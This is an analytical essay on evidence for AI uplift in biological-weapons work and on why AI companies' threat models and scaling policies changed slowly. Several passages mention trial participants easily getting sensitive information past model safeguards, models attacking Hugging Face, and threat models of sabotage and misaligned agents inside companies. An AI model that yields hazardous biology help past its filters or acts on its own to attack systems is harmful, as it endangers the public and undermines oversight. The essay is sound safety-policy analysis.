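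Peppin and colleagues concluded in late 2024 that the available evidence did not support the popular concern about AI and biological weapons. That was fair for the models of the time, but the evidence was thin. RAND compared only a small number of plans, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. One consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, took part in both trials and in the tests of Claude 3, for which Anthropic reported "minor uplift" without full details. All the participants worked on paper, so the trials could not show whether anyone could carry out a plan.

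### At the computer and at the bench

Two trials published in early 2026 tested novices on harder tasks, one at a computer and the other in a laboratory. They used models of about the same age, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and got very different results.

The fourfold gain comes from the computer trial in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had no scientific background and spent two months on written questions, alternating between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task, either with a model or without one. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

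The 95% confidence interval for the fourfold gain was 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four sets of questions where a comparison was possible, novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet. Most participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models.

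The groups were small, and some participants had experience testing language models, unlike a typical novice. Everyone also knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried. But the effect was large enough that these problems probably don't explain all of it. The claim that AI supplies missing knowledge looks sound for questions that someone can answer at a desk.

The laboratory trial is the best evidence on whether that knowledge is enough. Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI in biology, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. For eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience came in for four-hour sessions, five days a week. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use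 the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous content switched off.

The staff taught participants about safety and about using language models, but gave them no laboratory instructions. Participants had to work out how to complete five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that researchers often use. The people who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

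Four of the 77 people with models completed all three of the trial's core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with models succeeded more often at growing human cells (69% against 55%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers later pooled results from all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

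So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to succeed. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if the model doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if it tripled them. The results make a dramatic effect from those models unlikely, but a moderate one is still quite possible.

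The setting was also artificial. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, so their work was easier than a real attacker's in those respects. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, work in the evenings and ask other people for help.

The results only partly support the sceptics who stress hands-on skill. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that participants needed to see some of the work done. Yet more than half of the people with only the internet learned to grow cells, which experts had expected beginners to find hard without a teacher. Most failures came in the other two core tasks.

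The models caused some of these failures. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models often gave incorrect advice (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem, especially in the DNA assembly task. This matters for forecasting because a better model can correct bad advice more easily than it can teach someone to handle equipment.

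### Why a trial can be out of date before it ends

A careful trial takes longer than a leading model stays in the lead. According to METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run the Active Site trial, four people worked on it for more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Participants got GPT-5 about six weeks after the start and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The results appeared six months later. Companies usually have between a few days and a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

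By November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues had reported that newer models gave more accurate advice on the problems that participants had been unable to solve. Nobody has repeated the trial with those models, so we don't know whether novices would now succeed. But given the better advice, the 5.2% success rate is not a reason to feel reassured about the models of late 2026.

Newer systems could also reduce the need for manual skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, includes an experiment in which OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran instructions for a laboratory robot, which joined pieces of DNA. A novice with such a robot would have fewer manual techniques to learn, but getting access to the robot would be a new obstacle.

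Some of what Active Site learned will last longer. Experts used to disagree widely about how much novices could do without AI, and now there is a measured figure. METR's researcher proposes running large trials about every six months and using quick tests for the models in between. If a trial finds that a model is too helpful, the company can tighten its safeguards. This would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the company cannot take it back.

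The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for the LAB-Bench question set. METR's researcher thinks a shortage of people who can organise such trials is a bigger obstacle than money. If so, companies and governments could have commissioned one well before 2025.

### Acting without proof

Anthropic had to decide on safeguards for Claude Opus 4 before any of these results existed. In its own small planning trial, people with the model scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet, well below the company's fivefold warning level. Anthropic still activated its ASL-3 safeguards when it released the model in May 2025.

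Anthropic called this decision precautionary because Opus 4 did too well on its tests for the company to rule out the danger. The new safeguards covered a narrow set of tasks related to CBRN weapons and included filters that check both what users ask and what the model answers.

After this decision, Anthropic would apply safeguards unless it could show that a model was safe, rather than wait for evidence that it was dangerous. This is reasonable when a mistake could kill a great many people and the safeguards are affordable, as Anthropic found them to be. However, a company that tests mainly whether a model helps novices will take precautions mainly against novices, even if the risk from specialists using the model is just as uncertain.

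The evidence was still unclear nine months later, in February 2026, when Anthropic wrote that biological risk was in a "zone of ambiguity". The company had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it admitted that its own uncertainty made the argument weak.

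METR's researcher drew a more definite conclusion from the Active Site trial: AI contributed less to biological risk in mid-2025 than most experts had thought. This does not contradict Anthropic's view, since a risk can be lower than expected and still too high to dismiss.

### The case for worrying about specialists

Unlike novices, specialists can tell when a model's answer is wrong, ask precise follow-up questions and carry out the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why AI systems have helped trained researchers in other studies but did not clearly help the novices in theirs.

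*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, points out that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. An experienced microbiologist who has never worked with viruses, for example, needs far less help than a novice.

If models improve gradually, they will probably enable some specialists to carry out an attack before they enable novices, who need more help. Trials with novices could then keep showing little effect for years after the danger from specialists had become serious, and so fail to give early warning.

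The direct evidence on specialists is limited but points the same way. In 2026, before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested how well biologists with doctorates could plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Out of a maximum score of 1, those with AI models averaged 0.64 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, although even the best plans were not fully workable. Like the January 2024 trials, this trial tested plans rather than laboratory work.

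METR's researcher wants others to start designing laboratory trials with experts now, but expects them to be much harder to run than trials with novices. Experts are difficult to recruit. Success is also hard to define in original research, where there is no established procedure to follow. The work needs closer supervision too, because the results could be dangerous. These difficulties help explain why researchers began with novices, but they have nothing to do with which attacker is more dangerous.

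Some new tools help both novices and experts. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents make specialist biological software easier for novices to use and let experts generate and test many more designs.

### The scientists in Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure

The strongest recent evidence about specialists comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could have supported the development of biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knew, no company had published such evidence before.

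Two cases involved research that could make viruses more dangerous, one on bird flu and the other on a mosquito-borne virus. In another, someone used Claude to write a grant application about how a family of viruses evades the immune system. The last two concerned venoms and toxins, mostly with medical aims. Several projects had links to state-backed research, and one was due to take place at a military institute. Anthropic banned the accounts it found.

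All the people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Such research can lead to vaccines and painkillers as well as weapons, and scientists in a secret weapons programme may not know its purpose. Anthropic treated the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers were seeking out its models for sensitive work, and "not of the imminence of biological threats".

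The cases cannot show that specialists outnumber novices among dangerous users. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and it was looking closely at institutions linked to hostile states. In one 30-day search of activity from such institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A novice who openly asks for help making a weapon will probably be refused automatically, and the request would probably not be notable enough to include as a case.

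The disclosure shows how the choice of attacker affected the safeguards. In the venom and toxin cases, the researchers were neither novices nor working on known weapons, and Anthropic's filter let most of their work through. The company explained that this "was by design", because the filter was meant to keep known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects out of the hands of novices.

Anthropic designed its safeguards around novices partly because its tests had found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both 2025 models, were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. By September 2026 the company could no longer give that assurance about its newest models, and had therefore put broader restrictions on Claude Fable 5.

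### Do safeguards against novices stop anyone else?

Defenders of the focus on novices can reply that if a filter blocks instructions for a known weapon, it blocks them for a virologist as well as for a student. A company that starts with the largest group of possible attackers may therefore get some protection against the others without extra effort.

Anthropic's cases partly support this. Its filters blocked the requests for help with the mosquito-borne virus that first drew its attention. They also kept the bird flu researcher from using stronger models for the sensitive work, and Anthropic judged that the weaker ones had provided mainly clerical help. But the filters did not stop Claude Opus 5 from helping to write the whole grant application on immune evasion in about an hour. The filters worked even against specialists when their subject was already on the list of dangers, but often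 failed when the research was new or had an obvious medical use.

Broader filters would also block people developing drugs and vaccines. If one company turns scientists away, they may go to a competitor with weaker safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities was through programmes for trusted users, which would check who people are and where they work.

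Such programmes weaken the argument for starting with novices. Someone with no laboratory, employer or research record would struggle to qualify, so a safeguard designed to stop specialists would also keep out most novices. That safeguard would still have been hard to justify in 2023, when models could do little for a specialist and checking every user's background would have seemed excessive.

### What experts expect

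Officials still take the biological threat seriously. In a speech on 13 October 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. He added that the outcome he feared had not yet happened, EconoTimes reported. That year MI5 had set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which brings together security and technical experts, including some from the UK AI Security Institute.

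Many national security specialists put less-skilled attackers first. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, describe a survey of more than 100 of them by the Institute for Security and Technology. About 70% thought that AI was already meaningfully increasing the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would do so within two to three years. They saw the main danger as AI making such weapons easier for less-skilled people and states to develop. Including states matters because a government with a weak biology programme has money, buildings and time that a lone novice does not.

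Opinions like these are more useful when they include numbers. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many participants in the Active Site trial would complete the three core tasks. The group consisted of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The table gives the median predictions.

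| Group | With internet only | With internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, though there were only 17 of them. They apparently overestimated how easily a beginner could do their kind of work, with or without AI. This is a reason not to rely on specialists' intuitions about novices.

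Parry and colleagues also asked how likely it was that people would deliberately or accidentally cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The forecasters then considered what they would think if a similar trial with newer models had a different result. If 5% of the people with models succeeded, the median forecast for an outbreak was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% if 25% succeeded, and to 1.3% if half did. These three answers lie close to a straight line:

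risk in 2028 (%) ≈ 0.2 + 0.02 × s

Here s is the percentage of novices with AI models who complete the core tasks. If s were zero, a risk of about 0.2% would remain from accidents, states and people who already have the skills. If s is 5%, novices' new abilities add 0.1 percentage points, a third of the total risk. At 10%, they would account for half. The forecasters expected s to be 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, so by their estimates novices would account for more than half of the risk only near the end of the decade.

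This is a rough calculation from median answers, and it doesn't separate the two groups cleanly. A model that helps many novices in a laboratory would probably help specialists too, so some of the increase would come from specialists. The dates are also uncertain, because these forecasters overestimated the 2025 models in the laboratory, while most forecasters have underestimated new models on written tests.

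## Why were the threat models slow to change?

Companies often added new risks to their policies quickly, but were slower to settle on keeping them there, agree with one another about them and find out how serious they were. Some reviews changed too little, and early investments made other choices more expensive. For a time, Anthropic's own rules also discouraged it from concluding that a model was dangerous. But some of the resistance to change was intentional, because a safety commitment does little good if the company can drop it as soon as it becomes inconvenient.

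### How long the changes took

The table gives an early public warning or test for each of five risks, and a company threshold or rule that followed.

| Risk | Early warning or test | Threshold or rule that followed | Delay | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents acting on their own | March 2023: ARC's test of GPT-4 | September 2023: Anthropic's replication threshold | 6 months | Anthropic downgraded it in October 2024 and added a threshold for sabotage in February 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research list in April 2025 |
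| Hacking | March 2023: the GPT-4 System Card | December 2023: OpenAI's threshold | 9 months | OpenAI decided in September 2026 that a model had reached its highest level. Anthropic still had no threshold in December 2026 |
| Weapons work by experts | March 2022: the drug-discovery experiment | December 2023: OpenAI's threshold | 21 months | Google DeepMind and OpenAI put less weight on experts in 2025. Anthropic added state programmes in March 2025 and redefined the threshold twice in 2026 |
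| Internal use | May 2023: Shevlane and colleagues | April 2025: OpenAI's rule on protections before large-scale internal use | 23 months | METR assessed agents inside four companies in early 2026 |
| Manipulation | March 2023: the GPT-4 System Card, on disinformation | December 2023: OpenAI's threshold for persuasion | 9 months | OpenAI removed it in April 2025. Google DeepMind added one in September 2025 |

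The table makes the companies look slower because it measures delays from a warning, which is much weaker than evidence of danger. GPT-4 failed ARC's test, for example. Some of the delays are negative if they are measured from strong evidence instead. OpenAI had a hacking threshold more than two years before models it was testing attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI reacted within weeks. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave two reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: the attack, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

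The longer delays came after the first thresholds. OpenAI moved autonomous replication to its research list shortly before a report on a new test, RepliBench, suggested models were close to managing it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz) pointed out the timing and argued that OpenAI should have kept replication among the risks it tracked most closely. An assessment of internal use across several companies came almost three years after Shevlane and colleagues suggested testing models before companies used them. That assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covers the danger from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR called the exercise a pilot.

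Counting policy revisions would overstate how much the threat models changed. Anthropic issued eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, but a new version does not always contain a new view of the threat. Version 3.2, for example, only changed the role of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the bodies that oversee the company. GovAI noted that the February 2026 rewrite did drop hacking, nuclear and radiological risks, but gave no reason, so readers could not tell what evidence had changed the company's mind. GovAI guessed that Anthropic now thought these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

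### Reviewing too seldom or changing too little

A company's threat models can become outdated because the company rarely reviews them, or because each review changes them too little. Anchoring would cause the second problem. A simple model helps separate the two.

Let G be the gap, just before a review, between what AI models can do and what the threat model assumes they can do. The review closes a fraction k of this gap. Capability then moves ahead by an amount d before the next review, so the next gap is:

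next gap = (1 − k) × G + d

The gap settles when each review closes exactly as much as capability adds between reviews. That happens when k × G = d, so:

G = d / k

Suppose that an important ability doubles every four months and that a company reviews its threat model once a year, so the ability doubles three times between reviews (d = 3). If the company corrects its view completely at each review (k = 1), it is 3 doublings behind just before the next one, which is an eightfold difference in ability. If it corrects only half the gap each time (k = 0.5), it is 3 doublings behind just before the first review, 4.5 before the second and 5.25 before the third. The gap eventually settles at 6 doublings, a 64-fold difference. These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of how far behind any company is.

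Anchoring and infrequent reviews can produce gaps of the same size before a review. A company that corrects half the gap every six months and one that corrects the whole gap once a year both settle at 3 doublings behind just before each review. Just after a review, the second company is up to date, while the first is still 1.5 doublings behind. Freshly revised text is therefore the best place to look for anchoring. If a company has just reviewed its policy and still leaves out something it already knows, the review schedule cannot explain the omission.

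Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is a test of this kind. The new text left out hacking, the danger that led Anthropic to withhold its Mythos model that year. Anthropic may have overlooked hacking despite a thorough review, or it may have deliberately left it out because it judged that hacking would not cause the most severe kind of harm. The rewrite also added a threshold for sabotage by AI systems, which shows that the staff were not simply attached to the threats of 2023.

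Reviewing more often is not always better, because a rushed review may achieve less. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. It had found that the shorter interval forced teams to keep running tests when they could have been improving them. In terms of the model, doubling the interval doubles d, so the change pays off only if k at least doubles as well. (That interval governed tests of AI models rather than reviews of the threat models behind them, but the trade-off is the same.)

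The model also assumes that a company can see the current state of AI when it holds a review. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of a filing for Anthropic's share offering. In October 2026 Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own research until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened in the past. If a company's information is L doublings out of date, its reviews can correct only the part of the gap it can see, and the gap settles at:

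G = d / k + L

At the same four-month doubling time, using six-month-old information adds 1.5 doublings to the lag, even if staff weigh it honestly and with open minds.

Some thresholds can be confirmed only after a delay. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, one sign that AI research had become fully automated would be new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months in a row. Thezvi calculated that about three generations would pass before OpenAI could confirm this, and probably more, since each generation would speed up the next. OpenAI also has an earlier sign, a model that works as a superhuman research scientist.

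Companies can avoid the wait by acting on forecasts. Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met by a doubling in the pace of AI progress that the company observes or expects. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newest model did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is heading.

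### How a head start grows

Path dependence could slow a company even if it reviewed its threat models often and honestly. The economist W. Brian Arthur explained the mechanism in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which models people choosing between two technologies that each become more attractive as more people adopt them. Chance events early on can decide which one wins, and everyone may end up with the worse one even though each person chose sensibly given what earlier people chose.

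Arthur also used a mathematical game called the Pólya urn. An urn holds one red ball and one white ball. A player draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Before the first draw, red's expected long-run share is one half. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one white, and red's expected long-run share rises to two thirds. On average, later draws leave it there:

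(2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 2/4) = 2/3

After that single draw, red has a three in four chance of ending up as the majority. The lead also gets harder to undo over time. With two red balls and one white, one extra white ball makes the colours equal. With 200 red and 100 white, the shares are the same, but it takes 100 extra white balls.

Early work on biological weapons may have had a similar advantage. A company that had run a biology test on one model had a reason to run it on the next, because the scores would be comparable. Other companies could then report their own scores on the same test for comparison. Each published score made the test more useful, even if the threat it measured had become less important. A new test of agents had no earlier scores to compare with, so the first company to report one learned little about its competitors.

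Written policies could make it awkward to replace a test. Anthropic's first policy named placeholder tasks for testing autonomy, but its staff later used tasks they considered better. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it listed this among the cases where it might have broken its own rules, because one reading of the text required it to amend the policy first. It then stopped specifying tests in advance, partly because predefined tests might miss new risks. This made the tests easier to update but made it harder for outsiders to check that the company had run the tests it promised.

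Staff can reinforce a priority in the same way. Biologists will propose better biology trials, and a company with nobody working on manipulation is less likely to get a proposal for a trial on it. This is plausible, but hard to check without knowing how many staff worked on each subject.

Laws make old categories harder to remove, though they can also add new ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. It returns nuclear and radiological weapons to one of OpenAI's main risk categories, although the company still builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats. The description of the middle risk level for weapons still includes the novice and the comparison with the tools of 2021.

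The law also put manipulation back on the list of risks, about a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, but it has not produced a test for it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, has set no levels for it, and prefers to monitor models after release.

The main reason to doubt that the urn explains much is that it leaves out evidence. Players learn nothing about which colour is better by drawing a ball, whereas companies did learn about new dangers and added tests for them. A fairer check is whether latecomers made different choices. In the tests based on the framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, for example, biology and chemistry together made up one of seven areas. This suggests that a group with less invested in biology could spread its effort more widely. It is only one case, though, and the older companies were starting to cover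 new risks at about the same time.

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave another reason for slow change in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984). They argued that customers, employees and governments prefer organisations that are reliable and can account for what they do. Doing things in much the same way each time makes an organisation reliable and accountable, but also hard to change. Reliable organisations are more likely to survive, so most surviving organisations resist change. Hannan and Freeman called an organisation inert if it reorganises much more slowly than the conditions around it change.

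By this definition, a company that rewrites its policy every year could count as flexible in most industries but inert in AI. Laws such as California's SB 53, which hold companies to their published frameworks, may increase inertia by rewarding routines that a company can document and repeat. However, Hannan and Freeman expected inertia to grow with age, and the leading AI companies are young.

They also thought organisations could change their outer parts fairly easily, but that changing core features, such as goals, was slow and risky. Anthropic's record fits this well. Holden Karnofsky began pushing for what became version 3.0 in February 2025. The company published two smaller revisions within the next three months, but the rewrite took a year.

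### Karnofsky on why revision was hard

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy. When version 3.0 came out in February 2026, he published a long personal account of what had gone wrong with the earlier policy.

According to Karnofsky, the policies were meant to push companies to prepare safeguards urgently, to try out practices that governments might later require, and to help people agree about the risks. He had not expected them to lead to a long voluntary pause in AI development, and had always thought of the 2023 policy as a first version that the company would improve.

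Many others took the policy as a promise to stop if the safeguards were not ready, and Karnofsky complained that they treated it as a "sacred cow". When Anthropic made a commitment less strict, they tended to see the change itself as dishonourable, whether or not the new text was better. He wanted people to judge each revision on its merits. He thought it should be hard to change a good policy for a bad reason, but the pressure he described made all changes hard, including well-justified ones.

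The policy had worked well in one respect. Anthropic needed many teams with other priorities to cooperate on stopping jailbreaks that would help novices make chemical or biological weapons, and Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, thought they would not have done so without a public goal. Yet he was "pretty uncertain" whether protection against those particular uses had deserved so much effort. His account is unusually direct evidence that an early threat model, in this case a written threshold for novices, can direct a large part of a company's safety work.

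Security had a similar problem. Anthropic concentrated on a few measures to prevent model theft, such as limiting how much data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thought these measures were reasonable, but worried that the company had neglected less glamorous work that would have protected it against many kinds of attack.

The worst difficulties came from thresholds that Anthropic had not yet reached. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that, within about two years, models would reach the thresholds for helping state weapons programmes and for greatly accelerating AI research. People generally understood that the policy would then require security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without halting development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much.

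Finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky described "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on schedule. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements, but he had felt the pressure and wanted to remove it.

Karnofsky also thought a pause would achieve little. A company may go through a long period in which it can no longer show that a model is safe but cannot yet show that it is dangerous. Anthropic had already spent nine months in that position with biological weapons. He expected that if Anthropic stopped work during such a period, other companies would see an opportunity and the public would think it was raising a false alarm.

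His solution was to separate three jobs that the old thresholds had combined. Version 3.0 has recommendations for what the whole industry should do, reports on how dangerous Anthropic's models are, and a public list of ambitious but achievable goals. A finding of high risk no longer forces the company to stop, so the people who write the reports have less reason to avoid that finding.

Karnofsky led this change and works for a company that benefits from it, so he is not neutral. But his admission that commercial consequences had put pressure on safety judgements is more believable because he had little to gain by making it. GovAI also accepted that the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold.

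On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's lower threshold for automated research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out and the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, which is close to what the old threshold would have required.

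After the threat of a pause was gone, the company declared in its November filing that a threshold had been met, as Karnofsky's explanation predicts. However, a company that sells shares also has legal reasons to warn investors about serious risks, so the new policy may not fully explain the declaration.

Removing the pause did not by itself make Anthropic's risk judgements convincing. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument with access to some private information, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

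### Secrecy and competition

Outsiders could correct a company's threat model more quickly if they could see its evidence. In its risk report for August 2026, Anthropic wrote that early signs pointed to AI progress accelerating by less than a factor of two, its threshold. Zinner reports that METR saw the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration.

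METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Because the figures were so close to the threshold, a reader who had only the public version could not have taken part in the debate.

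Anthropic explained that it had removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A detailed account of how AI automates a company's research could help competitors do the same, and details of a dangerous result in biology could help an attacker. Companies therefore often have the most reason to withhold the evidence that would do most to change outsiders' minds.

According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company must now disclose each time it redacts something from a public risk report. But it no longer has to share the unredacted report with all staff who have regular clearance, only with at least 200 employees, so fewer people inside the company can notice a mistaken assumption. Anthropic also plans more reviews by outside organisations, which could make up for this if the reviewers see enough.

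Competition is a common explanation for slow change, but it explains delays in adopting safeguards better than delays in revising threat models. New safeguards can be expensive, and a company that adopts them alone gives its competitors an advantage. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, estimated that the company's new monitoring required about 20% in extra computing. Anthropic made a broader version of the argument when it explained version 3.0, saying that if careful developers stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

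Writing down a new threat takes little effort, so competition alone should not stop a company from doing it. Competition becomes a reason for delay when naming a threat commits the company to burdensome measures. Under Anthropic's old policy, formally recognising a new danger meant accepting future obligations, possibly including a halt in development. A company in that position has a reason to leave a threat on a list for further study. This incentive could have delayed recognition of any of the risks in the table, although nobody outside the companies can show that it did.

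Competition also leaves some room for a company to act alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said no particular incident had prompted the delay. Karnofsky had doubted that any leading company would slow down significantly because of a policy like Anthropic's. Six weeks may be too short to prove him wrong, but the delay was voluntary and no threshold had required it.

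### The case for commitments that do not bend

Karnofsky's critics can reply that the pressure he described was a sign that the old policy was working. A promise to stop matters only when the company has strong reasons to continue. If the company may rewrite the promise at that point, outsiders can't use it to predict what the company will do, and employees who want to stop can't appeal to it.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (August 2026), Thezvi expected that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expected companies to act if a model had not technically crossed a threshold but was obviously dangerous in the way the threshold was meant to catch. He therefore trusted the people somewhat more than the written thresholds. He still wanted companies to honour a threshold even when they thought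 a particular crossing should not count, because otherwise it was not a commitment.

The history of the threshold for automated research shows why he was concerned. Anthropic changed it again on 8 July 2026, one week before the date by which METR thought the company might have crossed it. The new text clarified that the threshold would not apply if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if AI was making research much faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic said it wanted to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement but had found this difficult to define.

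That may well be right, but the people who decide whether a model has met the threshold had just changed it. In this case the change did not help Anthropic for long, since it declared the threshold met four months later.

OpenAI's policy raises the same issue. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025, OpenAI described safeguards that would let it release more capable models. Some safety experts praised the clearer categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, were concerned about the change.

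Even a careful critic can have trouble judging how much a revision has loosened a promise. Thezvi called the new text a large retreat from the old commitments, but added that it made little practical difference, because the old rule also let safeguards reduce a model's risk to an acceptable level.

He objected more strongly to how OpenAI now handled dangers nobody had identified. The 2023 framework had a separate category for "unknown unknowns". The 2025 framework drops it and leaves OpenAI to add new risks as it discovers them. This is more flexible in theory, but it gives staff less reason to look for new risks. In this case, a fixed duty to look for them would have helped the company revise its threat models sooner.

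Rigidity can therefore help or hurt, depending on what a company commits to. A company that commits to a fixed description of the attacker may keep preparing for a threat that has become less important. Anchoring is less likely if the company commits to searching for new threats, or to publishing its reasons for dropping an old one. A promise to maintain a safeguard protects against the temptation to save money, but as Karnofsky found with security, it can also keep effort in the wrong place.

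GovAI's analysts first reacted badly to version 3.0, mainly because dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible signal of danger, unlike a report that finds high risk and then justifies a release. But they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. The old policy had an escape clause, which at first applied in an extreme emergency and later applied if any competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

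They thought Anthropic could have stopped when the old policy required it, kept the promise and used the escape clause, or dropped the promise openly. Stopping would have meant falling behind, and using the clause would have tempted the company to claim that its own models added little risk. They preferred dropping the promise openly, and the new reports and goals made them more positive about the policy as a whole. They also argued that the industry should not settle on one approach too early, because current frameworks would become unsuitable as AI improved.

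Their approval came with conditions. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's, and some might copy the weaker commitments without the reports. GovAI suggested modest promises that Anthropic could have made whatever its competitors did, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before it released especially capable models. These would commit the company to a certain amount of effort and scrutiny while leaving it free to change its mind about where the danger lies.

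## Which risks were missed or given the wrong weight?

Most of the serious AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 involved risks that companies had listed by 2023. The GPT-4 System Card, for example, covered hacking, disinformation, advice on self-harm and AI systems acting on their own. Companies rarely missed a whole category of risk. More often they left a gap in their protections against a known risk, or passed it to other policies that had weaker tests.

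A better threat model would probably have helped most at OpenAI, which in July 2026 ran hacking tests on its own models without the monitoring it used elsewhere. It would have helped least with sexual deepfakes, because the danger was already well known and a simple product rule could have prevented much of the harm.

### Hacking campaigns run with AI

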